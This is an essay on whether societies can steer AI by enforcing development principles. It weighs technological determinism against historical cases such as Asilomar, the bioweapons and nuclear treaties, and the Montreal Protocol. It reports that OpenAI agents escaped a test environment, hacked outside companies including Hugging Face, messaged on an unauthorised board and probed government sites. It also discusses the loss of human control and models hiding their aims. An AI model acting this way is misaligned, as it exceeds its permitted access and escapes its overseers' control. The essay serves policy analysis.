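# Can humans steer AI by fixing the principles of its development?

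## The claim, its terms and why it is argued over now

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and they compete to release each new model first. Many people inside and outside those companies think humans can still choose the technology's course, and that societies can keep control of AI by setting and enforcing principles for how companies develop it. Others expect competition, or the technology's own momentum, to keep AI on much the same course whatever principles people agree on. The argument became political in 2026, after AI systems broke into outside companies without anyone instructing them to, and the heads of rival firms called within hours of one another for a slower pace.

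The idea predates the alarm about AI. Clark (2018), then at the AI company OpenAI, presented an early version to a committee of the US House of Representatives. He argued that if researchers, companies and policymakers deliberately worked out norms for building AI, they could shape the culture in which the technology developed, and legislators would later have agreed conventions to use as templates for law.

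A stronger version comes from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he wrote that AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it" and on the societies that govern it. He rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. Whether a criminal can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how the developer tested them. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the company trained it, how well researchers can see what is going on inside it, and whether the company is willing, or legally obliged, to hold it back when something looks wrong.

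Most of these examples concern what one developer does with its own model, and few people would deny that such choices matter. Extending the claim to the whole field is harder, because careless developers build AI too. In its strongest form, the claim is that people can choose the path AI takes, and keep choosing it, by writing down principles and enforcing them on everyone who can build powerful AI.

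"Path" means which systems developers build, in what order, how fast, and under whose authority. Order matters because a tool for detecting a dangerous behaviour is much more useful if it exists before the behaviour appears. Authority matters because a strict limit on the pace of development could still leave every important decision to three or four company boards. People who agree that AI can be steered disagree about how much. Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable, so for him steering means influencing how AI is developed and how fast. Senator Bernie Sanders, who has pushed to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced systems, assumes that people have much more control.

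### Rules for developers and values for models

Development principles are rules about how companies build AI, how fast they build it and what checks they build it under. One example is a requirement to let outside testers examine a model before its release. Such rules differ from the values that a company tries to train into a model. Anthropic's constitution sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, and why. OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company's models should act.

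Development principles are easily confused with the values trained into a model, because companies publish both and describe both as principles. But a development principle binds people and firms, which a regulator can inspect and a court can fine, while a trained value holds only as well as the training worked. Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic on overseeing AI systems, wrote in September that researchers have no reliable way to align these systems with human intentions, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", as Nolan reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026). If Marks is right, a well-written constitution cannot replace rules about what a company must do when the training fails.

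"Fixing" principles is ambiguous too. It can mean settling them, so that everyone knows what they are and can hold a developer to them, or making them permanent. The claim requires only the first. Permanence would be a strange goal in a field whose facts change every few months, and companies do not promise it. OpenAI's *Our principles* includes a principle of adaptability, which says that the company expects to update its positions as it learns more and will be open about when, how and why its principles change. However, a principle does little to restrain a company that can rewrite it as soon as following it becomes expensive.

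### How companies make a frontier model

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the few companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A model that counted as frontier AI two years ago may be unremarkable now.

Developers train these models in stages. In pretraining, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, repeatedly predicts the next fragment in an enormous body of text and other data, and an algorithm shifts the parameters slightly so that the prediction would have been better. After trillions of fragments, the program has learned grammar, facts, programming and a fair amount of reasoning, but it can't yet use them dependably for people. Developers teach it to do so in later training by showing it examples of good answers, rewarding the answers that human or automated judges prefer, and setting it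 tasks with checkable results, such as repairing software. Much of the effort to instil values happens during this later training, as does much of the work of turning a model into an agent, a system that pursues a task over many steps, using a computer as it goes.

Training compute is the amount of calculation all this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. For pretraining, engineers use a rule of thumb:

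C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of text fragments. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to make each prediction and four more to work out how to correct it. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion fragments, needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Rule-writers like this number because a developer can calculate it before training starts, but nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists. It is only a rough guide to danger, because better methods produce a more capable model from the same compute.

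Recursive self-improvement is the prospect that worries people most. AI systems would do the research that produces their more capable successors, which would then do the next round of research, and so on. Anthropic disclosed in June that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Writing code is some way short of deciding which experiments to run, so this is only a partial form of recursive self-improvement. Even so, Amodei said in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI.

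### Four conditions

For the claim to be true, four things have to hold together: room for choice, testable principles, compliance and lasting control.

There is room for choice if different decisions would lead to different AI. Technological determinism is the view that human choices barely alter how technology develops. If it is correct, even perfect obedience to the rules would change very little. A milder version of this view is common among AI developers. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Connor Martin describes "a collective fatalism in the industry", the belief that if someone can invent a technology, sooner or later someone will. That belief counts against an indefinite pause, but it leaves open when the invention arrives and what safeguards are in place by then, which is why Martin can report the fatalism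 and still see a point in slowing down.

A principle is testable if an outsider can tell whether a developer has kept it. "Build AI responsibly" fails this test because every company will say that it does. Actual commitments can be nearly as hard to test. When OpenAI halted the training of its latest models in September, it said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", as Condon reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). The pause was a real sacrifice, but the condition for ending it was the company's own confidence, which nobody outside can measure. If outsiders cannot detect a breach, they cannot punish it, so the principle restrains only developers who would have behaved well without it.

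Rivals also have to comply with the principles. Martin compares the position of OpenAI and Anthropic to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both slowed down. If enough developers defect, the least careful one sets the path for everyone. Competition between countries makes this worse. Amodei concedes that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows, because Chinese projects that had not slowed would otherwise pull ahead.

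Lasting control means that people remain able to notice and correct mistakes, even when AI systems are much more capable than they are now. A society might choose well, write clear rules and see every company obey them, and still lose control if the rules permit a system that nobody can later stop. Martin thinks that once models are more capable than the people who design and train them, humans have "by definition" lost the ability to impose their will. But this doesn't follow by definition, since shareholders routinely use audits, rival advisers and the power to dismiss to control managers who understand the business far better than they do. Whether any equivalent would work on an AI system that can anticipate the audit is an empirical question.

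Because the claim requires all four conditions, it deserves less confidence than a quick look at each might suggest. For illustration, someone who gave room for choice an 80% chance, and each further condition an 80% chance if the earlier ones held, would give the claim a 0.8⁴, or about 41%, chance. Meeting one condition can also make another easier to meet, since a rule that outsiders can check is easier to enforce. The answer may vary from principle to principle. Amodei expects states to find it much easier to ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons, than to agree on a speed limit for self-improvement, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

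### What happened in 2026

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a closed test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July and suspended development of its models. At first the attack looked like the work of one or two agents. METR, a research institute that evaluates AI systems, then found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, and that some 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

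The economic damage was small and nobody was hurt. But Amodei was alarmed by what more capable systems could do if they behaved this way, and feared that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. This forecast comes from the head of a competing firm, though he added that milder incidents had happened at Anthropic as well. The incident itself is better evidence than the forecast, and it bears directly on lasting control because a leading developer had failed to contain its own systems during a test it was running.

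A week after the disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) that the signatories, some of them senior executives, wanted the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary.

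Early in September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that neither company was acting responsibly. Researchers had left AI companies with such warnings before, but this time current colleagues backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Such estimates are personal judgements that nobody can check against past cases, but they are not confined to a few dissenters. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, which Nolan cites, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question concerned humans losing control of AI. Meanwhile, OpenAI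 told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

Berkowitz, in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026), reports the statements that AI company heads made on Saturday 12 September, with times in US Eastern. Amodei published his first essay on pacing at 10 a.m. An hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI had not joined earlier calls for restraint, wrote "Dario is right." OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier", and at 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. None of them had yet settled what "slow" would mean in practice.

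Agreement did not extend much further. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta objected to a coordinated slowdown. David Sacks, who has advised President Donald Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he said, people would know that their calls were a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. The suspicion is reasonable, given that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars. But Altman also said that weekend that OpenAI would delay its share sale because of safety work, which suggests that its call was not purely for show.

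Governments did less than the companies had asked. In the last full week of September, Trump and Chinese president Xi Jinping agreed to share information about AI dangers, but Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". That same week, OpenAI stopped training its newest models for the second time in three months, after its agents acted unexpectedly on federal government websites. On 29 September, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on safety, which Trump called "morally binding", as Basu reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). By the end of November, Amodei had outlined legislation with speed limits on AI self-improvement, and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* had proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

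## Whether the path of a technology can be chosen

The cleanest test of whether people choose the course of technology would be to run history twice. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding evolution, changing some small early event, and letting it run again. He expected very different animals. *Are Technologies Inevitable* applies the thought experiment to inventions such as the wheel and the steam engine. Since nobody can rerun history, people who think technology's course is largely fixed look for the closest substitutes in the historical record: inventors who worked separately, civilisations that grew up separately, and societies that turned down a technology their neighbours used.

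### The argument that the course is fixed

Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all human work, applied this kind of evidence to AI in a 2025 essay, "The future of AI is already written". The company concluded that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", whatever anyone decides now. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago quotes the essay at length to rebut it. The title compares Mechanize's outlook to John Calvin's doctrine that God has decided in advance whom to save.

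The argument starts from simultaneous invention. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray applied to patent the telephone on the same day in 1876. Kelly (2010), in *What Technology Wants*, notes that at least three other people had built working models years before, so the United States would have built telephone lines without Bell. Mechanize finds similar timing in AI. It estimates from the revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, that enough computing power for a model like OpenAI's GPT-4 first existed around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, explained such coincidences in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. Key ideas for training neural networks existed long before computers were cheap enough to make them useful. A breakthrough can't come much before computing is cheap, and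 it is unlikely to come much later, because any doctoral student can then experiment and stumble on it.

The near-tie between Bell and Gray in inventing the telephone is good evidence that individual inventors are replaceable. It is weaker evidence that whole societies can't choose a technology's path, because both men drew on the same telegraph technology, applied to the same patent office and hoped for the same customers. We can't infer from it what would happen if a law changed those conditions for everyone. An AI company that says "if we don't build it, somebody else will" may well be right about its own choice, but that argument doesn't apply to a rule that also binds its competitors.

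Separate civilisations also arrived at similar tools and institutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed independently for more than 10,000 years, yet both irrigated their fields, laid out cities in grids, and kept tax officials and professional armies. Mechanize infers that a problem often has only one efficient solution. Drago offers the wheel as a counterexample. People in Mesoamerica put wheels on children's toys, and the Maya built a raised road more than sixty miles long, but nobody made a cart. Some historians point out that the region had no suitable animals to pull one, but that doesn't explain why people there had no wheelbarrows.

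Maas, in *No True Scotland*, suspects that convergence looks stronger than it was because so much evidence of other paths has perished. In the second century, for example, the Kushan built wooden towers near modern Peshawar that were at least 400 feet tall, far taller than almost anything in Rome, but lightning repeatedly set them alight and they burned down entirely. The case for convergence also risks circularity, because anyone who counts a society as a civilisation only if it had stone monuments, roads and a standing army will find that civilisations converge on those things. These cases show that a people can know about a useful device and leave it alone for centuries, but they have limited bearing on AI because today's developers read one another's papers and hire one another's staff.

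Mechanize explains why societies abstain from some technologies and not others by contrasting nuclear power with nuclear weapons. Countries could hold back nuclear power because coal and gas did the same job at a similar price, but nothing substitutes for a nuclear weapon, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop the spread. Mechanize thinks AI is like the weapons, because machines could in principle do any task and a country without them would fall far behind. It also predicts that AI agents that replace workers will eventually outcompete tools that assist them. Drago objects that this reasoning can't be disproved, because whenever people do restrain a technology, Mechanize can reply that it offered no decisive advantage. The objection is fair unless someone settles in advance which technologies count as decisive. Mechanize also concedes a good deal, since it says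 that delaying such a technology or regulating its use "may be possible" and rules out only forgoing it entirely.

### Competition as the driving force

Dafoe's paper "On Technological Determinism" (2015) offers an explanation for these coincidences and convergences, which Dafoe calls military-economic adaptationism. A group can ignore a new technology as long as everyone else does. Once one group adopts it and gains wealth or military strength, the others must adopt it too or lose resources to that group. Over generations, the ways of life that remain are the ones that made use of powerful technology, even if nobody wanted that result. An old argument against determinism is that technology merely opens a door. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours in reply that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

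Technologies are selected at several levels. Psychology and local culture can determine what a few people build for themselves. A technology needs resources to spread widely, so it faces economic competition, and eventually military competition from neighbouring societies. A society that survives both can still fail by ruining its environment.

Dafoe's main case is Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from the early seventeenth century, gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns. (Farmers kept some matchlocks to scare off animals, so Japan never lost the technology as completely as Dafoe suggests.) The sea protected Japan from foreign rivals, so it could keep this policy for about two centuries. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships, showed what their cannon could do, and promised to return with more ships. After fifteen years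 of upheaval, Japan had a new government determined to learn all of the West's industrial techniques. Japan had made a real choice, but it lasted only until another country was able and willing to end it.

Cases this clear are rare, because governments usually see the threat coming and adopt technologies before an enemy forces them to. Dafoe admits that this makes the theory hard to test, since a historian can attribute the same decision to an ideology of national greatness. Milner and Solstad support the theory in *Technological Change and the International System*, where they argue that countries adopt new technology to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion, and that competition between states affects how willing leaders are to speed adoption.

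Dafoe thinks military competition has declined a lot in the modern era. If so, the pressure it creates can rise and fall. The theory predicts that a lone abstainer loses. It doesn't predict this for a group of rivals who can hold one another to an agreement, unless a power outside the group keeps developing the technology. Much therefore depends on whether such agreements can work.

Countries that fall behind in a technology also don't suffer for it immediately. Ding and Dafoe argue in *Engines of Power* that general-purpose technologies such as electricity affect military strength broadly but with a delay, partly by raising productivity. If AI follows that pattern, a country a year behind the frontier would not be coerced by a stronger military the next year. But the delay could be shorter for AI because it increasingly helps build its own successors.

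### The argument that people shape technology

Earlier writers such as Jacques Ellul and Lewis Mumford described technology almost as a force with its own direction. A later generation of historians and sociologists, the social constructivists, studied the records of particular inventions and found people arguing over designs without knowing which would prevail. Household refrigerators could have burned natural gas. According to MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability*, they run on electric motors because the power industry influenced what consumers chose.

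Dafoe noticed that scholars who study decisions up close tend to find choices, while those who study centuries tend to find trends that no one chose. Dafoe compares them to scientists studying the sea. Wind and thrown stones explain the ripples and the Moon explains the tides, and it would be a mistake to deny the tides because nobody can see the Moon pulling. The refrigerator fits this picture fairly well. The power industry's influence determined which motor it used, but it's hard to believe that households would otherwise have gone without cold food.

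In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that innovation has a direction as well as a speed, and that powerful people tend to set that direction. Britain's early factories raised output for decades before they did much for workers' pay. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) summarises how Acemoglu applies this argument to AI. Machines can replace workers, make them more productive, or create new tasks for them, and in Acemoglu's view developers have put too much effort into replacement. Some of the resulting technology is "so-so automation", such as self-service checkouts, which is good enough for firms to adopt but does little for productivity.

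So-so automation is a problem for Mechanize's argument, because it means a technology can spread widely without being the most efficient solution. A tax system that favours equipment over wages may be enough to make a firm automate. Still, showing that firms sometimes automate badly doesn't prove that assistive AI will remain competitive once automation works well. Acemoglu wrote in Project Syndicate in 2025 that AI could complement human abilities but "is developing in a different direction". His claim that AI could complement human abilities is a forecast, as is Mechanize's claim about the long run.

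Determinism also faces a moral objection. The philosopher Shannon Vallor, author of *The AI Mirror* (2024), regards talk of inevitability as a way for people who are making choices to avoid answering for them. Véliz (2026), in *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*, recommends asking who benefits when the public believes a prediction. Mechanize's co-founder Tamay Besiroglu told the *New York Times* that the company wanted a fully automated economy "as fast as possible" (quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *New AI Startup Wants to Take Your Job ‘as Fast as Possible'*). Mechanize fairly clearly benefits if engineers think this outcome is coming anyway, because they will be easier to recruit.

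The belief that technology is beyond control could be true even if it is convenient. *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities* (Dotson, 2015) raises a more substantial worry, that the belief is itself an obstacle to democratic control. People who hold it have little reason to try to control technology, so the belief is to some extent self-fulfilling.

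### Arrival, timing, form and control

Determinists have their strongest case when the question is whether a capability will be developed at all. If many parties want it, the methods are public and computing keeps getting cheaper, somebody will probably build it unless a ban holds almost everywhere and almost indefinitely.

Timing is more open to choice. Mechanize half agrees, since pursuing automation "as fast as possible" would make little sense if nobody could affect the date. Drago lists decisions that sped up AI. Google published the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, although keeping it secret might have been more profitable. Wealthy donors funded OpenAI as a non-profit without expecting a return. OpenAI released ChatGPT although most people there did not expect it to succeed. Drago concludes that such choices brought general AI decades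 closer, which is more than the evidence supports. Experts have sharply shortened their forecasts since 2020, which shows that progress surprised them but not what caused it. If Dafoe is right about cheap computing, others would probably have taken the same steps within a few years.

However, a difference of a few years in when a technology emerges can greatly change its impact. *Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society* (2024) explores how much time and place matter through a thought experiment about the atomic bomb. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, less than a year before the war in Europe. If they had discovered it five years earlier or later, a different country might have had the bomb first, or the war might have ended without one.

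The social shaping of technology is most useful for understanding what form a technology takes, including whether AI assists people or replaces them. Mechanize calls this a false choice. Drago thinks assistive tools could stay competitive for a long time, partly because so few people can advance the frontier that where they choose to work affects what companies can build. Drago reports that one researcher turned down a billion-dollar offer from Meta. Researchers' influence will weaken if AI systems take over more of the research. Drago also expects workers to pay for tools that keep them employable, but they can do so only while they have wages, so the market for assistive AI could collapse if AI replaces enough workers first.

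Determinism explains least about who controls a technology, because competition rewards societies that use it regardless of who owns it. Britain had local power stations, which the historian Thomas Hughes thought suited its local democracy, but a national grid replaced them around the Second World War, when they became too expensive. The government then nationalised the electricity industry and sold it four decades later, and the country kept a national grid through both changes of ownership.

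Some technologies may favour one kind of control. The political theorist Langdon Winner argued that nuclear power needs centralised development and heavy security, whereas wind and solar power do not. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to Mechanize from a milder determinist, warns that under full automation a government would no longer depend on its citizens' labour, and so would not need to give them good lives. If full automation is coming, it matters even more who holds power beforehand.

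### Changing the order of arrival

If people can shift a technology by a few years but seldom prevent it, they can still try to change which technologies come first. Differential technological development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Dafoe's example for 80,000 Hours is the seat belt. A seat belt doesn't need an engine, so somebody could in principle have had it ready for the first cars, decades earlier than drivers got it. Researchers can also prepare a defence, such as a vaccine against a disease that has yet to spread, or a substitute, such as solar power cheap enough to displace coal. Pacing has the same purpose but slows the dangerous technologies instead.

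Dafoe favours trying to choose a technology's path but doubts how often it can work. Someone has to identify two feasible routes, and anyone who could reliably identify even one would have the makings of a great business. They then have to predict where each route leads, including the later inventions it makes possible. The market may also have supplied the protective technology anyway. For example, researchers worried about AI safety helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. But the method also made chatbots good enough to sell, so companies would have needed something like it regardless. Dafoe suggests that without any investment in safety, it might have arrived two years later. On this reasoning, safety funding does the most good on problems that customers will not notice in time, such as a model that hides its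 aims from its developers.

Drago's best example is renewable energy. Governments and investors supported it while it was uneconomic, and it now competes with fossil fuels on cost. Dafoe thinks people often overstate such cases, and that costs and benefits usually matter more than early choices. The two views can be reconciled, since subsidies worked on solar panels only because the panels could become cheap. Nobody yet knows which AI safety methods could become competitive with similar support, which is a reason to fund several.

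### The Collingridge dilemma

Choosing an order takes foresight, and David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why foresight usually comes too late. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. Once they know, industries, habits and laws have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. In the early days of the motor car, a British royal commission thought the car's worst problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads. By the time the more serious problems were obvious, many American cities had spread out so far that people could hardly live in them without a car.

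Collingridge thought some control was still possible. Because prediction fails so often, he recommended favouring decisions that people can easily reverse, and finding mistakes quickly. Dafoe similarly advises asking, before making a large investment, whether it will make a different path harder to choose later.

In 2026, AI is at several points on Collingridge's curve at once. Chatbots and coding assistants are well along it, because many businesses already depend on them. Autonomous agents are near the middle. The July attack on Hugging Face replaced speculation about runaway agents with a detailed record of one failure, and organisations that are only starting to use agents can still decide what to let them access. Recursive self-improvement is near the beginning in terms of knowledge, because its effects are still mostly guesswork. But dependence is further along, since a company that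 has handed most of its coding to AI, as Anthropic has, will be reluctant to take it back.

AI fits the curve less well than the car did. New models appear every few months, so what people learn about one generation may not hold for the next, and knowledge can lag behind the technology indefinitely. But a model is easier to alter than a city. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can restrict or withdraw it within days, though nobody can recall a model once its parameters are free to download. By the time the effects of self-improving AI are clear, the leading companies will probably be unable to work without it. Rules made before then will rest on incomplete evidence, and some will need correcting.

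## What past attempts to restrain technologies achieved

In the early 1970s, biologists had to write rules for a technology before they knew how dangerous it was. They had learned to splice genes from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Nobody knew whether a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus would be harmless or spread cancer. Scientists and governments have also tried to restrain biological weapons, nuclear weapons, chemicals that destroy ozone, and the editing of human embryos, with mixed results. In each case it helps to ask what rule people adopted, who enforced it, how anyone could have spotted a breach, and what happened.

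### Recombinant DNA

In July 1974 a group of American scientists led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, asked colleagues to suspend the riskiest experiments with recombinant DNA. The following February about 150 molecular biologists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed on how to resume them. This account comes from *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) by Donald Fredrickson, who ran the National Institutes of Health, the US government's main funder of medical research, during most of the controversy that followed.

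*Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment, to be matched to the estimated risk of an experiment. At the lowest level, researchers wore laboratory coats and did not eat at the bench. At the highest, they worked behind air locks, showered on the way out and used microbes that could grow only in the laboratory. The scientists put off some experiments, such as copying toxin genes, and expected to relax the rules as they learned more.

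In 1976 the NIH turned the recommendations of the 1975 Asilomar conference into guidelines for recombinant DNA research, which institutions that took its money had to follow. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried recombinant DNA on two patients with an inherited blood disease, in Israel and Italy, without authorisation. The NIH penalised his existing grants and restricted his access to new ones for three years, according to LeRoy Walters's foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. The NIH could not enforce the guidelines on companies that did not take its money, but *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) notes that these companies complied voluntarily. Breaches were also fairly easy to notice, because academic biologists make their careers by publishing and gain little from a secret experiment.

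In *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, Berg (2004) writes that scientists universally observed the moratorium, and that hundreds of millions of later experiments caused no documented harm to public health. He could vouch only for laboratories whose work other scientists could see. Walters, who sat on the NIH's advisory committee, estimates that the whole process delayed research by two or three years at most. The NIH had dropped most of its oversight by about 1982. It might have done so sooner if the 1976 guidelines had included a clear procedure for revising them, because without one, a proposal to loosen a rule could look like an attempt to break it.

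Asilomar is good evidence that researchers will pause for a risk they can't yet measure. But because the danger turned out to be slight, we can't learn much from it about whether their containment would have stopped a real one. Berg doubts that the model would work where economic self-interest is strong. Even some academics resented the precautions. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes Francis Black of Yale, who complained at an earlier Asilomar meeting that precautions would mean fewer grants and slower progress against cancer. AI researchers went to the same site in 2017 to adopt principles of their own, but no funder was ready to enforce them.

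Some biologists now want a similar moratorium on mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror images of life's usual molecules. They too know little about the risks. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards* quotes the notes of a British government meeting in 2025: "We won't understand many risks associated with mirror life unless it comes into being". But nobody has yet built a mirror organism or a business that depends on one, so keeping a moratorium would mean giving up little. A moratorium on AI would mean giving up more, because AI systems and businesses that depend on them have existed for years.

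### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in March 1975, a month after Asilomar. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, and 188 states have joined. It has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped draft the treaty, then greatly expanded its weapons programme after signing. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and an ostensibly civilian organisation called Biopreparat hid much of their work. Some of them used gene splicing to make germs resist antibiotics, one of the dangers that had worried the scientists at Asilomar. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and the Russian government admitted the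 truth only in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Western governments learned how large the programme was from a scientist who defected in 1989.

Imperiale and Casadevall call the Biological Weapons Convention a remarkable achievement because in 50 years there has been no documented case of one state attacking another with a biological agent, but they don't mention the Soviet programme. States seem to have kept the rule against using these weapons, while the Soviet Union, a founding member, spent well over a decade breaking the rule against developing them. What people propose for AI is closer to the rule against development. The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk also shows that a dangerous technology can kill people before anyone decides to use it.

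### Nuclear weapons and missiles

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have placed all dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the system was working. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites one lesson researchers draw for AI, which is that rivals will not regard a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

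Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to work towards disarmament. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks compliance, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends this split between treaty and inspectorate as a precedent for AI. Inspectors track uranium and plutonium, which take large plants to produce. In 1992 their samples revealed that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it admitted, but North Korea still left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. In Iraq, inspectors didn't grasp the extent of a hidden weapons programme until after the Gulf War of 1991, even though part of it was at a site they had visited.

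President John F. Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. Kennedy was giving a warning rather than a careful forecast, so a better measure of restraint is how many countries gave up their pursuit of nuclear weapons. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for the law site Verfassungsblog, Matthijs Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, and finds that they abandoned most of them. Only ten countries are known to have built a bomb, including South Africa, which later dismantled its weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't fully explain this restraint, since many of the countries that held back were American allies who could rely on American weapons.

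The two superpowers also limited their own arsenals, and Amodei has drawn on this precedent for self-improving AI. He argued in September that a country would lose little by slowing it from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", just as caps on missiles left each side able to deter the other, ABC News reported. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers, which could be counted by satellite. But they did not limit the warheads on each missile, so both sides fitted several, and the number of warheads kept rising. A cap on training compute could fail in the same way, because developers can train more capable models with the same compute as training methods improve.

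Later treaties did limit warheads. The world's stock fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to roughly 12,000, though the end of the Cold War was probably the main reason. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026, and no outside power could have compelled either country to renew it. As *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) explains, states generally enforce arms control through reciprocity, each complying only while the other does.

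Amodei's analogy is weakest on the value of a small lead. A six-month lead in self-improving AI might gain a country a great deal, whereas another hundred missiles add little for a country that can already destroy its enemy.

In *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, Fauchet (2026) takes encouragement from the fact that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. This is the most important success of the nuclear age, but it's weak evidence that countries will limit development, because they built tens of thousands of warheads in the same period.

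### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators and propelled aerosol sprays. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They soon tightened the limit, and industrialised countries agreed to end almost all CFC production by 1996.

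The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so refusing to join meant losing suppliers and customers. A fund paid poorer countries to switch to substitutes. Every country eventually joined, and together they have phased out nearly 99% of the chemicals the protocol controls. A UN-backed panel expects the ozone over Antarctica to recover to its 1980 level around 2066.

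Air measurements can reveal breaches of the Montreal Protocol without inspectors having to know in advance which factory to visit. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012. Other teams traced much of the increase to eastern China, the authorities there cracked down, and emissions fell again within about a year.

The chemical industry made CFCs easier to restrain than most technologies. A few companies dominated production, and DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's supply. DuPont had fought regulation for years, but it came to support international limits as it worked on replacements it could sell. Some uses still had no good substitute in 1987, and the prospect of a binding limit gave companies a reason to find one. Many of the substitutes were potent greenhouse gases, so in 2016 countries amended the Montreal Protocol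 to cut those too.

### Heritable genome editing

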